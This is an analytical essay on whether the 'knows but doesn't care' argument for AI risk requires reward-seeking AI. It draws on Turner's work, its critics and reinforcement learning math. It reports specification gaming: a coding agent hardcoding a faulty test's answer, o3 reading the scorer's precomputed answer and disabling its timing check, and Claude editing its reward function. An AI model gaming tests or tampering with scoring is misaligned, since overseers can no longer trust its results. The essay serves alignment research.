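# Does the argument that AI may know but not care require AI that pursues reward?

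## The argument about knowing and caring, and its move to the training objective

Much of the concern about advanced artificial intelligence depends on a distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it. A con artist often understands very well what the victim hopes for. Similarly, a machine could understand human wishes in detail and still use its abilities for something else, because its understanding and its goal came from different sources. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could do serious harm and how to prevent it, developed this argument in the 2000s and early 2010s. They mostly had in mind a machine whose goal a programmer would write by hand.

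Developers of today's leading systems train large neural networks on enormous amounts of text, then score the networks' outputs and strengthen whatever produced the high scores. They don't write the goal into the code. Defenders of the argument have responded that the goal is in the training objective, and that it is flawed because the people and programs that do the scoring make mistakes. The researcher Alex Turner raises a further objection, that a score shapes a network without the network pursuing the score.

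The argument may require an AI that pursues reward, in which case Turner's objection, if sound, seriously weakens it. Or it may require only the weaker claim, which is harder to deny, that training strengthens whatever scores well even when the scoring is wrong, regardless of what the network pursues.

### The genie and its goal

Rob Bensinger gave the older argument its slogan in a 2013 essay on the forum LessWrong, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering people who thought the argument for AI danger was self-refuting. One of them, Richard Loosemore, had argued that a machine too confused to tell "maximize human pleasure" apart from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about everything else too, and so would pose no threat. On this view, if the machine is clever enough to understand what we meant, we only have to tell it to do that.

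Bensinger thinks this dilemma leaves out the case of a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that knows exactly what its makers meant but gives that knowledge no weight. Its model of the world would include their values, but its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes from worse to better, might contain something else. Learning more about what humans want would not change the ranking unless the ranking already depended on it.

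The essay's argument depends mostly on timing. Programmers write what Bensinger calls a seed, an early system that goes on to improve itself into a superintelligence, and they write its goal when neither they nor it understand human values very well. By the time the system could tell them what goal they should have written, it is already running on the one they wrote. The natural fix is to instruct the seed to adopt the right values once it is clever enough to work them out. Bensinger replies that somebody has to code this instruction too, which means supplying a test by which the system will recognise the right values. If the test is slightly wrong, the resulting system will be too, and that may be a disaster if the system is very powerful. To write a perfect test, the programmers would have to have already solved the problem they hoped to hand over to the system.

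The usual reason to expect the test to be off comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group Bensinger also belongs to. Yudkowsky imagines a device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome happens. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask the Pump to maximise her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. You change the wish to forbid explosions, and she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each change exposes another thing you value and forgot to mention, until the wish has to contain everything you care about. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky says the point was always about how much you would have to get into whatever the machine values, not about what a clever machine could predict or understand.

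In 2013, Bensinger remarked that it is easy to put a reasoning machine in a feedback loop that rewards it for being smarter, but hard to build one that rewards it for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. He meant this as a reason to expect powerful AI to arrive before safe AI. The remark looks more important now because it already located the problem in the feedback, and it applies even if nobody writes a utility function.

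### GPT-4 and the missing goal slot

For years people had this debate without an actual AI system to examine. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was such a system and should have made MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He granted that they had never thought AI would fail to understand people. His claim was about a related task that MIRI called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that programmers can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. GPT-4 usually gives a sensible answer when asked whether an outcome is good or bad, and it generally does what people mean when they give it instructions.

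Barnett's evidence that MIRI had expected this part to be hard is fairly good. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, used the enchanted broom from *Fantasia* as a realistic picture of AI going wrong. The broom keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods, because Mickey left things out of its objective. Soares worried about two separate problems, getting the objective right and connecting it properly to the machinery that maximises it. Barnett says the first now looks easier, but he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

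Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it hard for a superintelligence to "predict what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down", and that the difficult part was always shaping what a system prefers. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings but is no more likely to work because of them. Another commenter similarly argued that a few lines of code could tell a system to dial a random number and ask whoever answers what is good, and no one thinks this solves anything. A third commenter found the telephone comparison unfair because a language model's judgement is already inside the system and has context that a stranger would lack. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, had summarized MIRI's position as "the hard bit is in making it care."

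A later reviewer of Barnett's post judged that the discussion essentially failed to make progress, which is true of the dispute over who had said what. But the participants did agree that capable systems will know what people want. They disagreed about what it would take to show that a system does or doesn't *care*. One commenter asked the MIRI side how they knew that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and what it would mean for that to be true or false. For the kind of machine imagined in 2013, you could find out by reading the utility function in its code, but a trained network has no written utility function to read.

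Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) turn this into an objection to the whole argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had noticed that people often write as though an AI had a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot", so that the same engine, with the same knowledge, would pursue whatever goal was put in the slot. Belrose and Pope see no reason for training to produce this design. They argue that networks trained as a whole for a task generally outperform ones assembled from separate reusable parts, and that a slot that could take any goal would require the network to keep a great deal of knowledge its current goal never uses. They expect training to produce a collection of rules of thumb triggered by particular contexts. People may then attribute a goal to the network as a convenient description of how it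 already behaves.

This is a serious problem for the 2013 version, in which Bensinger's genie keeps an old goal while its understanding grows. That story is hard even to state if nothing in the system corresponds to the goal as distinct from the understanding. Barnett, looking back a year later, made a similar complaint about behaviour: the old thought experiments had an AI rigidly following a misstated goal to its extreme, and language models mostly don't act like that. However, Belrose and Pope base their case against goal slots on what they expect to be efficient for training to produce, not on looking inside large models.

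Their own example also leaves more of the argument intact than they intend. They imagine a hospital that asks a language model for many operating plans, has a classifier estimate each plan's chance of provoking a malpractice suit, and carries out the plan with the lowest estimate. They argue that widening the search won't make this system blackmail anyone or hack its own server, but will turn up plans that happen to fool the classifier, such as having the staff clean the operating room repeatedly and never operate. That is a good reply to the fear that the system secretly wants to avoid lawsuits. But patients would still go without surgery, because the classifier made a mistake and the process selected for it.

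### Training by reward, with a coding agent

A language model starts out as a network that predicts text. Developers then put it through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is trained on the scores. The *policy* is the trained system, seen as a mapping from a situation, such as a conversation or a folder of code, to the probability of each action it might take next. An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from start to finish. The *grader* scores the attempt, and may be a human rater, a second network that imitates human raters (a reward model), or a set of software tests. The score is a number called the *reward*. The training program then makes an *update*, adjusting the network's internal parameters slightly so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar situations and actions that led to low reward become less likely. Developers repeat this over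 a very large number of episodes.

The reward goes to the training program, which uses it to change the policy. The policy need never see the number.

Suppose a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs code, must write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, averaging the two middle values when the list has an even length. Its code earns a reward of 1 if it passes all ten tests and 0 otherwise. Nine of the tests are correct, but the tenth mistakenly requires an output of 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, when the right answer is 2.5.

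Correct code fails the tenth test and scores 0. The same code scores 1 if it has an extra line that returns 2 whenever the input is exactly 1, 2, 3, 4. The people who set the exercise would prefer the first program if they looked at both. So this is a *grader error*, meaning that the grader scores an action differently from how the people it stands for would judge it if fully informed. Adding the extra line is *specification gaming*, or scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, which many people call reward hacking.

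The exercise is invented, but Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran something very close to it in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They gave models programming problems in which one unit test expects a wrong output. The model gets three turns, sees the expected and actual result of each test after every attempt, and by default may type a command to bail out if it notices a mistake or can't solve the problem. They count a model as gaming if it submits code that passes every test, including the wrong one. This was one of eight settings, including one with a sales agent that could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales and one with a data-entry agent given a task with no description.

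To find out what reinforcement learning contributes, the team compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks (in one pair, together with another training method). The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% across the coding settings and 43% across the others. Some of this is probably due to greater competence, since the earlier models sometimes could not get far enough into the complicated tasks to cheat. But the coding tasks, where the increase is largest, are also the ones that most resemble what the developers trained these models on.

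### The relocated argument

With these pieces the knowing–caring argument can do without a goal slot. Put the flawed goal in the training objective, and the argument runs like this:

1. The system learns what people want, and it also learns what its graders reward.
2. In some cases the two differ.
3. In those cases training follows the graders.
4. So the system comes to act against what it knows people want.
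5. In a powerful system, this is catastrophic.

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 takeover scenario is a well-known elaboration of the idea. The five steps are only an outline, which makes it easier to see what each one assumes.

The exchange over GPT-4 left step 1 with no real opponents, and step 2 requires only that graders sometimes err, which anyone who has written software tests will accept. In one case, a model visibly acted against what it knew the user wanted. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics processor. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the answer the scorer had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled the step that would have let the scorer measure the real running time. When the researchers asked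 o3 whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks it reliably answered that its gaming did fit, so the knowledge in step 1 can't always be found. The gaming also varied in frequency, appearing in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks and in every run on one particular task from another set.

Step 3 is ambiguous, because "follows the graders" can mean two things. In the median exercise it may mean only that, after enough episodes, the agent is more likely to add the extra line in situations like this one. METR's researchers describe it that way, saying that reinforcement learning finds and reinforces strategies that receive high reward, and that cheating is an effective strategy. But the phrase can also suggest that training has made the graders' approval the thing the agent is trying to get. The description of an update doesn't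 support that second reading. An update strengthens what the agent did, including any reasoning it wrote down on the way. The agent gets a 1 whether it added the line because it wanted a 1 or because it treats the expected outputs of tests as part of the instructions.

The same ambiguity matters more at step 4, which requires the behaviour to generalise. An agent that special-cases one list in one exercise hardly counts as a system that acts against what it knows people want. If the agent has come to pursue reward, the behaviour will generalise, since the agent will go against people wherever their wishes conflict with its reward. If it hasn't, someone has to show how far the habit extends. METR's o3 results don't settle which is the case because, as a footnote in METR's account explains, the model receives no reward for its score on METR's evaluations. METR takes the cheating as a sign of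 what o3 learned in training. A model that sought reward might have cheated because it mistook the evaluation for training or did not distinguish the two, while a model with a trained habit of cheating on scored tasks would need no view about reward.

Instructions give mixed evidence too. METR ran o3 twenty times on one task with each wording of an instruction not to cheat. The instructions had almost no effect, and the model still gamed the task in a majority of runs. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested more models in more varied settings and found that explicitly forbidding particular exploits reduced gaming substantially without ending it. So what these systems learned often overrides a plain statement of what the user wants, though not always. This is evidence against step 4 as a universal rule, but it doesn't justify rejecting the step altogether.

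An extra line in a median function does little harm, and METR called the cheating it saw relatively benign, mainly because it was so easy to spot. To get from such cases to catastrophe, the argument usually adds a premise about the system's goals. Soares gave a short version in 2025 on the podcast Clearer Thinking: if AIs don't care about us at all and use the world's resources towards their own ends, we tend to die as a side effect. The argument works for nearly any ends, but the system must have some. Reward is the obvious candidate once the argument locates the goal in training, and an agent that pursued reward strongly enough would have a reason to take control of whatever issues it. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, treats reward maximisation as one of two canonical stories. The other is deceptive alignment, in which the AI behaves well in training as a means to some different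 goal of its own, and reward matters to it only because a low score might lead its developers to change it.

One can read the relocated argument in two ways. The modest reading is the *selection claim*: training reinforces dispositions that score well where graders err, whatever goal, if any, lies behind them. A disposition here is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. On this reading, "doesn't care" means only that the system knows what people want but, in these cases, that knowledge does not control what it does. The stronger reading is *reward-seeking*: the system chooses actions because they lead to reward, even when the task calls for something else. Our coding agent would write the same extra line on either reading, and its training record would look the same.

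If the argument is only about selection, step 3 follows almost directly from how updates work, but its defenders still have to support steps 4 and 5 by showing that tendencies learned from faulty tests spread and develop into something dangerous. If the argument is about reward-seeking, steps 4 and 5 are much easier to defend, but step 3 then requires training to produce a system that wants reward, and the way updates work does not establish that.

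## What the claim that reward is not the optimization target says

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a LessWrong essay, makes the best-known case against treating trained policies as reward-seekers. It disputes textbooks as much as people who worry about AI. One standard introduction describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to "maximize a numerical reward signal". Turner, who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, admits that he used to believe trained agents were trying to get reward.

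The title sounds like a single thesis, and people on both sides have quoted it as one. Turner himself counted three claims in it when he returned to the subject on 19 December 2025, in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a policy pursues.
- Reward functions, as developers really use them, do not represent goals.
- Policies trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

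The essay's only prediction is about what trained policies will pursue. Someone could accept the rest of the essay and still expect that prediction to be wrong.

### What an update does and doesn't guarantee

The simplest algorithms Turner has in mind change a network's parameters, written θ, in the direction given by this formula:

∇J(θ) = E [ Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · R ]

J(θ) is the average reward that a policy with parameters θ collects, and ∇J(θ) is the direction of change in θ that raises it fastest. π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, so ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the change that makes the action the policy took more likely. The training program adds up these changes over the steps of an episode, multiplies the sum by the episode's total reward R, and averages the results over many episodes (the E).

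In the median exercise, R is either 1 or 0. An episode that scores 1 makes everything the coding agent did in it slightly more likely, and an episode that scores 0 changes nothing. Developers usually subtract a typical score first, so that a poor episode makes its actions less likely. Reward only multiplies the changes to the policy, and nothing in the formula requires the trained agent to try to obtain R.

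Reward is still the target in an obvious sense, because the formula adjusts the policy to increase J. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested in the comments distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the policy's target, and he disliked Turner's title because it implies that there is only one. In his wording, the claim about definitions is that the algorithm's target need not be the policy's, which is very hard to dispute.

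Some theorems in reinforcement learning show that, under certain conditions, a learning algorithm will arrive at the policy that collects the most reward possible. They don't apply to real agents, because they assume an agent that explores everything, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon be dead. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table estimating how good each state of the world is and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. After enough passes, a huge reward anywhere raises the value of every state on the way there, and an agent that follows the table will head for it. If this applied to people, Turner says, the learning in your brain could force you to cross the world to take a very rewarding drug.

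Turner allows one kind of exception. AIXI is a theoretical agent that by definition plans to maximize reward, and he agrees that it would kill everyone and then *wirehead*, meaning that it would feed itself reward directly forever. He doesn't think any practical training method leads to AIXI.

Evan Hubinger, a coauthor of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, replied to Turner that the paper was already explicit that nobody knew how to get an agent that really optimizes a given reward function. Turner answered that he kept having to explain the point, including to a senior researcher who got it wrong and admitted it. In a later retrospective, he described a talk in which Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers and was incredulous when Turner disagreed. One reader of that account thought the two had misunderstood each other,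 because Bengio was describing the training and Turner the policy. Turner thinks Bengio did mean the trained policies, though he says Bengio later seemed to back down.

The claim about definitions doesn't show what trained systems will be like. Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a review, retracted the review, and then restored it with a clarification. He said the essay was right that it isn't true by definition that trained systems seek reward, but that reward-seeking was "totally compatible" with the essay, and he thought various forms of it very likely.

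### Reward as a schedule of changes

In his claim about goals, Turner treats a reward as an event in training that alters the network. Rewarding a robot whenever it puts trash away strengthens whatever routines it has for recognising trash, moving towards it and dropping it in the can. Developers often read a reward function as a utility function, which ranks outcomes, so that the reward records how good it is to have the trash put away. Turner thinks this is usually a mistake, and he prefers to call the whole series of rewards a reinforcement schedule. Developers already treat reward as a training tool in the common practice of reward shaping, where they add small rewards for intermediate steps to help the system learn, without valuing those steps for their own sake.

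He concludes from this that people should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise, because training won't produce something that maximises the objective. He thinks they should instead consider what sort of cognition each reward builds.

Ngo objected that this goes too far in practice, since changing the reward is among the few good tools developers have for changing an agent's cognition. Developers who reward agents for lying will tend to get less honest agents, and they can suspect this without knowing in detail how rewards turn into thoughts. Turner accepted this point and resisted only the more ambitious idea that we know how to improve rewards beyond avoiding obviously bad ones.

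The relocated argument puts a flawed goal in the training objective. If Turner is right, the phrase "flawed goal" is misleading, because the objective doesn't contain a goal. But the coding agent's tenth test still rewards the wrong program, and both men expect rewarding the wrong thing to have bad effects. Another author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* asked whether the mechanism differs between "reward is an objective that works only by reinforcement" and "reward is not an objective and works only by reinforcement". He suspected it doesn't, and he seems to be right. The choice of words may well affect how people reason, which is Turner's worry, but it doesn't change what a faulty test does to a policy.

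### Pizza, trash and the cognition-updater

The prediction is that trained policies won't be *reward optimizers*. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses, for example, reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The definition is entirely about choices, and Turner says an agent can meet it without any explicit internal representation of reward or any procedure that searches for reward.

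In his main example, you go out for pizza with friends after work. You take a bite, and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Your brain then works out which thoughts and decisions led to the reward and makes them more likely in similar situations, a step researchers call *credit assignment*. Those thoughts were probably about the evening being fun, the shop being close, getting out your wallet, and raising the slice when it's in front of you and you're hungry. None of them was about reward, so the update strengthens habits and desires related to friends and food.

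Suppose you had been thinking that the pizza would be very rewarding, or that eating it would activate your reward circuitry. Credit assignment would pick out those thoughts too, and you would become a little more inclined to act for the sake of reward. Turner grants that this is a route to becoming a reward optimizer. The direct version of this route requires the agent to be thinking about reward already, since an update can most easily strengthen what the agent is already doing.

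Turner's second example replaces the word "reward", which in ordinary English suggests something pleasant that anyone would want, with *cognition-updater*. A person trains a robot by pressing a cognition-updater button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot becomes good at this and eventually learns how the button works. If it pressed the button itself, it would only become more likely to press it again, and a robot with a history of reinforcement for dealing with trash has no particular interest in that. It also has a reason to avoid the button, because it can foresee that pressing it would lead it to care about the button and leave the trash where it is. Turner thinks most goals would give an agent the same reason, and he suggests that this is why people usually don't wirehead either.

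The example is persuasive about this robot, which learned about trash before it knew anything about buttons. Turner considers the objection that an early agent might think "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it", and have that thought reinforced. He asks why it wouldn't equally think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it", when the training room happens to be blue. That is a fair reply for a system that starts with no knowledge. But a language model has already read a great deal about reinforcement learning when its own reinforcement learning begins, and Turner has since withdrawn the argument for that reason. Even in 2022 he had noted that he hadn't analysed training that begins with a pretrained language model.

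The word "primarily" also matters, because Turner expects capable agents to have weaker, secondary values to do with reward, though he says he holds his model of how this happens weakly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people offered pizza with no pleasure or pleasure with no pizza would choose the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This is nearly the choice he uses to define a reward optimizer, and most people would choose as a reward optimizer does. He can avoid concluding that people are reward optimizers, since he doesn't think pleasure is the same thing as the brain's reward signal and says he doesn't know how the two are related. But the footnote makes it hard to treat people as clean evidence that learning by reward doesn't lead to valuing reward.

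### Hardcoded tests and the 2025 follow-up

By 2025, leading models were gaming their tests so often that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all. He says he nearly agreed, and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had been wrong, before deciding that the question rested on a confusion. He argues that "reward hacking" has covered two different behaviours since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined the term in 2016.

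In *reward optimization*, the system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake. It might tamper with the reward function to make it always return the largest possible value, or search for whatever input its reward model scores highest. The other behaviour is specification gaming, such as hardcoding the answers to tests. Turner says that specification gaming accounts for almost everything we have seen, and that his 2022 essay was never about it.

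He made the same distinction in a forum comment, posted as TurnTrout, on a study of reward hacking. He allowed that the model in the study was "kinda" optimizing for reward, but in the sense that it aimed at things like passing the tests. He objected to the study's analogy with people who cheat for money, because those people already wanted money, whereas reward initially changes the model without the model wanting it.

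The follow-up's evidence that models don't pursue the reward signal itself comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gradually nudged their model Claude towards editing its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This supports Turner's prediction, but only for tampering, the crudest form of reward optimization. He acknowledges that there is no experimental data on the other forms, because nobody has a reliable way to test why a system acted as it did. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may mean that it wants to do well, may be repeating how AIs in stories talk, or may want the reward for some further purpose.

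Turner's claim that the essay was never about specification gaming is only partly convincing. It's true of the examples and arguments, which all concern an agent's attitude to the reward signal, but much less true of the definition. In the median exercise, an agent that writes a correct function completes the task but gets no reward, while an agent that adds the extra line gets the reward without completing the task. An agent that reliably adds the line therefore reliably chooses reward over the task. Turner's 2022 definition requires nothing more, and specifically doesn't require the agent to represent reward, so this ordinary test-gaming agent appears to qualify as a reward optimizer.

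Turner could answer that the choice has to persist across many kinds of situation, including ones where the only way to get the reward is to interfere with the signal. When he restated his claim as a forecast in 2025, he added the condition that the system must try to influence the reward signal itself. That condition properly separates the two behaviours, but it also makes the prediction much less likely to turn out false than the 2022 version.

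Some readers of the follow-up doubted that a line could be drawn between gaming the specification and hacking the reward. One gave the example of a model that was asked to minimise a running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another suggested tracing the chain of causes that ends in the reward number and asking where the system intervened. He counted the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera pointed at the work, so he classed tampering with it as gaming the specification, though he accepted that there are probably edge cases. On this view, o3 also gamed the specification in METR's test when it disabled the step that measured its real speed, though it intervened only a step or so before the reward number.

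Another objection was that the distinction hardly matters, because the two kinds of system would behave alike except in the rare case where one of them could overwrite the reward in the computer's memory, and in ordinary use there is usually no reward to overwrite. Someone replied that the distinction changes what developers should work on. Developers who were confident that a system wanted the reward signal would worry less about it learning an unforeseen goal in training and more about protecting the reward function from it.

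The most useful reply came from a reader who agreed with Turner that models like o3 wouldn't short-circuit their own reward, but still thought they were optimizing for reward in a weak sense. He thinks they "want" to solve the task, will solve it in novel ways that training never rewarded, and have an idea of "the task" that is closer to what gets reward than to what the person intended. If that tendency grows, he expects reinforcement learning to become unsafe for reasons similar to the old ones. Such a model is a third possibility, alongside the robot that cares about trash and the agent that wants its reward signal, and neither the 2022 essay nor the follow-up rules it out.

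### Which learners the essay covers

On 18 September 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target* saying that the post addresses "the model-free policy gradient setting", including algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO. Policy gradient algorithms use the formula above, or refinements of it. *Model-free* learning adjusts behaviour according to what has earned reward in the past. *Model-based* learning uses a model of the world to predict what each action would lead to, and picks the action with the best predicted outcome. For example, a model-based learner told where its cheese has been moved can go straight to the new place, whereas a purely model-free learner has to make some wasted trips to the old one.

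The cheese example comes from Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI who has become the essay's most persistent critic. He says that Turner's claims apply only to a narrow and largely obsolete class of learners, not the ones people care about. Humans plan with models of the world, and he argues that language models have learned to imitate this planning in an enormous range of situations. He says that reward *is* the optimization target for both, and that this is why Claude games its tests. He thinks the essay has done harm because readers miss the restriction and grossly overestimate how widely its claims apply.

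His best argument is that Turner's claim fails even when restricted to model-free algorithms, because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that does the planning itself. Suppose there are two levers, and the left one gives a reward of 1 while the right one gives 0. A very simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull the left lever. If we then stop training and swap the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever forever. Turner would predict this, since the network learned to take an action, not to pursue reward.

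A network with a memory can be trained in the same way, except that it is fed the history of its rewards and the levers are swapped repeatedly during training. Its parameters are then frozen. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, gets nothing, and abruptly changes to the other one, without any update to its parameters. The network has in effect learned to estimate the probability that the levers have been swapped, and to act on that estimate to get the most reward. REINFORCE contains no representation of an environment or a goal, yet it has produced a policy that follows the reward when it moves.

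Turner responds that Gwern misreads him. He says that his essay analysed only the model-free case, and that the lesson was always broader. He thinks a system does optimize reward when most of its power comes from an explicit search for high reward, as with AIXI. He doesn't count AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, because so much of its skill lies in a trained network that judges positions. Gwern replies that AlphaZero uses a simulator of Go to plan towards a reward for winning, and that it's hard to see what else its target could be.

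Gwern is right on the most important point, that the type of algorithm doesn't determine the type of policy it produces. Language model training is usually "model-free" in Turner's sense, but the trained model may well plan. So the 2023 note defends the essay less well than it seems to, because Turner can't infer from the training formula alone that a language model won't pursue reward.

But Gwern claims too much in the other direction when he says that reward is the target for humans and language models. In his own longer answer, he says that a model-based algorithm may learn something that does not optimize the reward, and that there is no sharp distinction because everything depends on the system, the data and the amount of training. When he gave humans as an example, someone replied that, as a human himself, he would not leave his family to spend his life in an Experience Machine, the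 philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device for supplying perfect experiences.

The levers and Go are also poor tests of Turner's prediction because in both, the reward and the task are the same thing. Nobody can give the network with a memory a choice between pulling the right lever and getting reward, so the experiment can't show which it would choose. It does show that training can produce a policy that tracks reward when the policy sees its rewards and they keep changing. That is relevant to coding agents that see their test results and try again, as in the experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, but it doesn't show what such an agent would do if it could pass the tests or satisfy the grader but not both.

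Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a theoretical case for the opposing view in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), which Bengio cited in the talk that bothered Turner. They consider an advanced agent that has to learn its goal from its rewards and plans accordingly. When people reward it for some state of the world, it can guess that what matters is either the state or the sending of the reward, and no observation will ever refute the second guess. They argue that, given some further assumptions, the agent will intervene in how the reward is supplied. Turner regards their argument as a very strong version of the idea that policies maximise reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. The argument is more careful than that, but it starts with an agent that already plans towards whatever its rewards indicate. Turner asked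 whether training would produce such an agent, and he would deny that it does so by default.

### Where this meets the five steps

The claim that reward is not the optimization target doesn't undermine the first two steps of the relocated argument, which are that the system learns both what people want and what its graders reward, and that these sometimes differ. Turner's later point that language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins supports the first step. The second is compatible with his claim that reward functions don't represent goals. Even if a reward represents no goal, and so can't represent the wrong one, a grader makes an error whenever its score differs from the one informed people would have given the same action. We can check that for the median function without asking what goal the tests express.

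The point about definitions applies to step 3, that training follows the graders where they err. It rules out the reading on which the policy must want the graders' approval. It doesn't affect the selection claim, which is more or less Turner's own account of updates, since he makes no exception for reward that a grader gives by mistake. He rejects the further inference that selecting for reward produces agents that seek it, which he compares to expecting evolution to have produced creatures that care only about spreading their genes.

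Turner's prediction that policies won't primarily pursue the reward signal bears on steps 4 and 5, the move from faulty scores to a system that acts against people and then to catastrophe. If he is right, those steps lose their simplest support, the assumption that the agent seeks reward. Gwern's objections and the third possibility raised by one of Turner's readers leave the prediction unsettled for language models. Even if it is true, steps 4 and 5 could still be true. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from using it to change what the robot cares about.

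## What training reinforces when graders make mistakes

More exactly, the selection claim is about a policy that sometimes acts on one disposition, G, and sometimes on another, H. If the policy earns more reward on average when it acts on G, then on average training makes G more common and H rarer. This holds even if G earns more only because of grader errors, and regardless of what G aims at, if anything.

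### A faulty test, worked through

Suppose our coding agent has two strategies. Under strategy H, it always does the task the user set. Under strategy G, it does the same unless it recognises a faulty test, like the one that requires 2 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, in which case it writes a program that passes the test. In each episode the agent follows G with probability p and H with probability 1 − p.

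Training adjusts the network's parameters, so we need a parameter that controls p. Let a single number z stand in for all of them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A z of 0 gives p = 0.5, and a z of −2.2 gives about 0.1.

The update formula takes the change that would make the agent's choice more likely and multiplies it by the reward. For z, that change is 1 − p when the agent chose G and −p when it chose H. The agent chooses G a fraction p of the time, earning R_G on average, and otherwise chooses H, earning R_H. So the average change in z is

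dz/dt = p(1 − p)R_G − (1 − p)pR_H = p(1 − p)(R_G − R_H)

where t measures the amount of training. Developers who subtract a typical score from every reward lower R_G and R_H by the same amount, so the gap between them stays as it was.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation of this form for GRPO, a common way of training language models that scores several attempts at a problem and compares each with the group. They work with good and bad solutions instead of H and G, and with scores adjusted for the group. Since a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, the probability itself moves like this:

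dp/dt = [p(1 − p)]²(R_G − R_H)

The training process has been compared to natural selection. Biologists use similar equations for competing types in a population, where a type spreads if its fitness is above average.

Now suppose 5% of the tasks have a faulty test. On those, G scores 1 and H scores 0. On the other 95% the two strategies do the same thing and get the same score, so the gap is 0.05. Solving the equation gives the training needed before the agent follows G half the time:

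| Starting probability of G | Units of training to reach 0.5 | Exploits at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 266 | 1 in 200 episodes |
| 0.01 | 2,164 | 1 in 2,000 episodes |
| 0.001 | 20,256 | 1 in 20,000 episodes |

The rows are meaningful only in comparison with each other, because the number of real updates per unit would depend on the learning rate and the network. An agent that starts with G at 0.001 needs about 76 times as much training as one that starts at 0.1, because it rarely tries G and each try barely moves p.

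Developers can also punish exploits. Suppose a monitor catches half of them and scores each one it catches −1. G then averages ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0 on the faulty tasks, the same as H. H has no advantage either, so an agent that already follows G 40% of the time would keep doing so. Scoring caught exploits 0 instead of −1 would only halve the gap and double the time. If the monitor catches a fraction c of exploits and scores them −k, G keeps its advantage as long as c is below 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of −4, catching a fifth of exploits is enough to remove that advantage.

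### When G gains ground

The example builds in several assumptions, and the selection claim is only as good as they are. Training favours G over H when:

- the grader's errors are systematic, meaning that they go with something the policy can detect or produce;
- the policy already exploits them occasionally, or finds out how by trying things;
- the updates credit the disposition to exploit errors, and not some accident of the same episode;
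- penalties don't outweigh the gain.

Random errors don't favour G. A grader that gets 20% of its verdicts wrong at random gives correct programs an average score of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2, so the agent still scores higher by writing correct programs. Rad and colleagues conclude that such errors slow learning without changing the final result, as long as the grader passes correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. When they trained a small model on Python problems with varying amounts of noise, it improved when the grader met this condition and got worse when the grader passed incorrect solutions more often.

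Real training is messier than the simple theory, but *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, largely supports the theory. In one of those studies, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% during training even though the rewards were flipped for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.85%. A different model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, which the theory doesn't predict.

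So a model can cope with a grader that is wrong about 40% of questions, while our coding agent learns to exploit a grader that is wrong about 5% of them. The agent can see the faulty test, but nothing in a question shows the model that its rewards are flipped, so the model can't easily learn a general habit of answering only those questions wrongly.

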